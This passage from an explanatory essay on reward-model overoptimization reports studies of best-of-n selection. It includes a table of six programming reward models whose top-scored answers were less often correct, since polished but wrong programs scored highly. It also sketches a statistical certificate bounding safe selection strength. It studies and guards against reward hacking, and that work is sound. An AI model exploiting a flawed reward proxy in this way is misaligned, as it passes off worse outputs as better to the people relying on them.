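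Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and two strong answers often meet the same criteria, so the figure of 40.3% doesn't mean that the initial rubrics were worse than guessing. The high-quality answers also came from a different model, so they may differ from those that optimizing Qwen3-8B-Base would produce. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the study doesn't establish whether people would agree.

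Gui and colleagues measured the top of the score distribution directly. They used public data on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. They used 13 learned reward models, which made 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the share among all 32. They call the difference the tail excess.

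The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. The table shows these six, with differences in percentage points.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Loss from best n to 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
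| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Where the best n is 1, any selection made the results worse. The incorrect programs with high scores looked more polished than other incorrect ones. They were about 13% longer and more likely to pass a syntax check, define the required function and include documentation.

To test whether the tail excess is useful in practice, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they limited n to the value that worked best there and measured the effect on the other half. In the six combinations above, this improved accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with 32 draws. A softer selection rule, tuned on the same ratings, did about as well.

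These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary measurements. All six reward models in the table also ranked answers little better than chance or worse, so a simple accuracy test would have flagged them. Ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a limit almost as well as the tail excess did, scoring 0.972 against 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure based only on the spread of the highest scores, which needs no ratings, did no better than guessing.

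But the study used 32 answers per prompt, too few to detect faults that only appear under stronger selection. In simulations by the same researchers, a proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the target and ranked outcomes correctly 83% of the time, but its errors were largest for the worst outcomes. The target rose until 32 draws and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations by 512 draws, which the correlation and ranking accuracy would not have revealed.

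### What a certificate would have to state

A company that wants others to rely on its guarantee should publish more than a correlation. The table uses the company's audit of 250 questions to show what a usable certificate for best-of-n might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the company measured the correlation | Ordinary answers from the current model to a random sample of user questions, compared within questions |
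| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Sample size | 500 new ratings, two per question |
| Badly overrated answers found | None |
| Divergence allowed | Chi-squared divergence up to 3.3, or best-of-8 |

With a normal proxy and the lower end of the interval, best-of-8 guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations. The company should then allow for bad answers that the audit missed. If the answers are independent, finding no badly overrated ones among 500 means, with 95% confidence, that they make up at most 0.6% of the total. Eight draws would then include at least one at most 4.7% of the time. If the rating scale spans six standard deviations, such answers can lower the average by at most 0.28, which leaves a gain of about 0.42.

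With 41 draws, the correlation alone still guarantees that the target won't fall, but the same calculation shows that a badly overrated answer could appear in 22% of batches and lower the average by up to 1.3 standard deviations. This audit therefore supports selecting among eight answers but not among 41. To certify selection among 41, the company would need more ratings, preferably of the highest-scoring answers.

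For a trained agent, the certificate would also need an upper limit on c, calculated from occupancy measures, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. In either case, the certificate expires when the company changes its model or its users start asking different kinds of questions, because either one changes the distribution on which the company measured the correlation.
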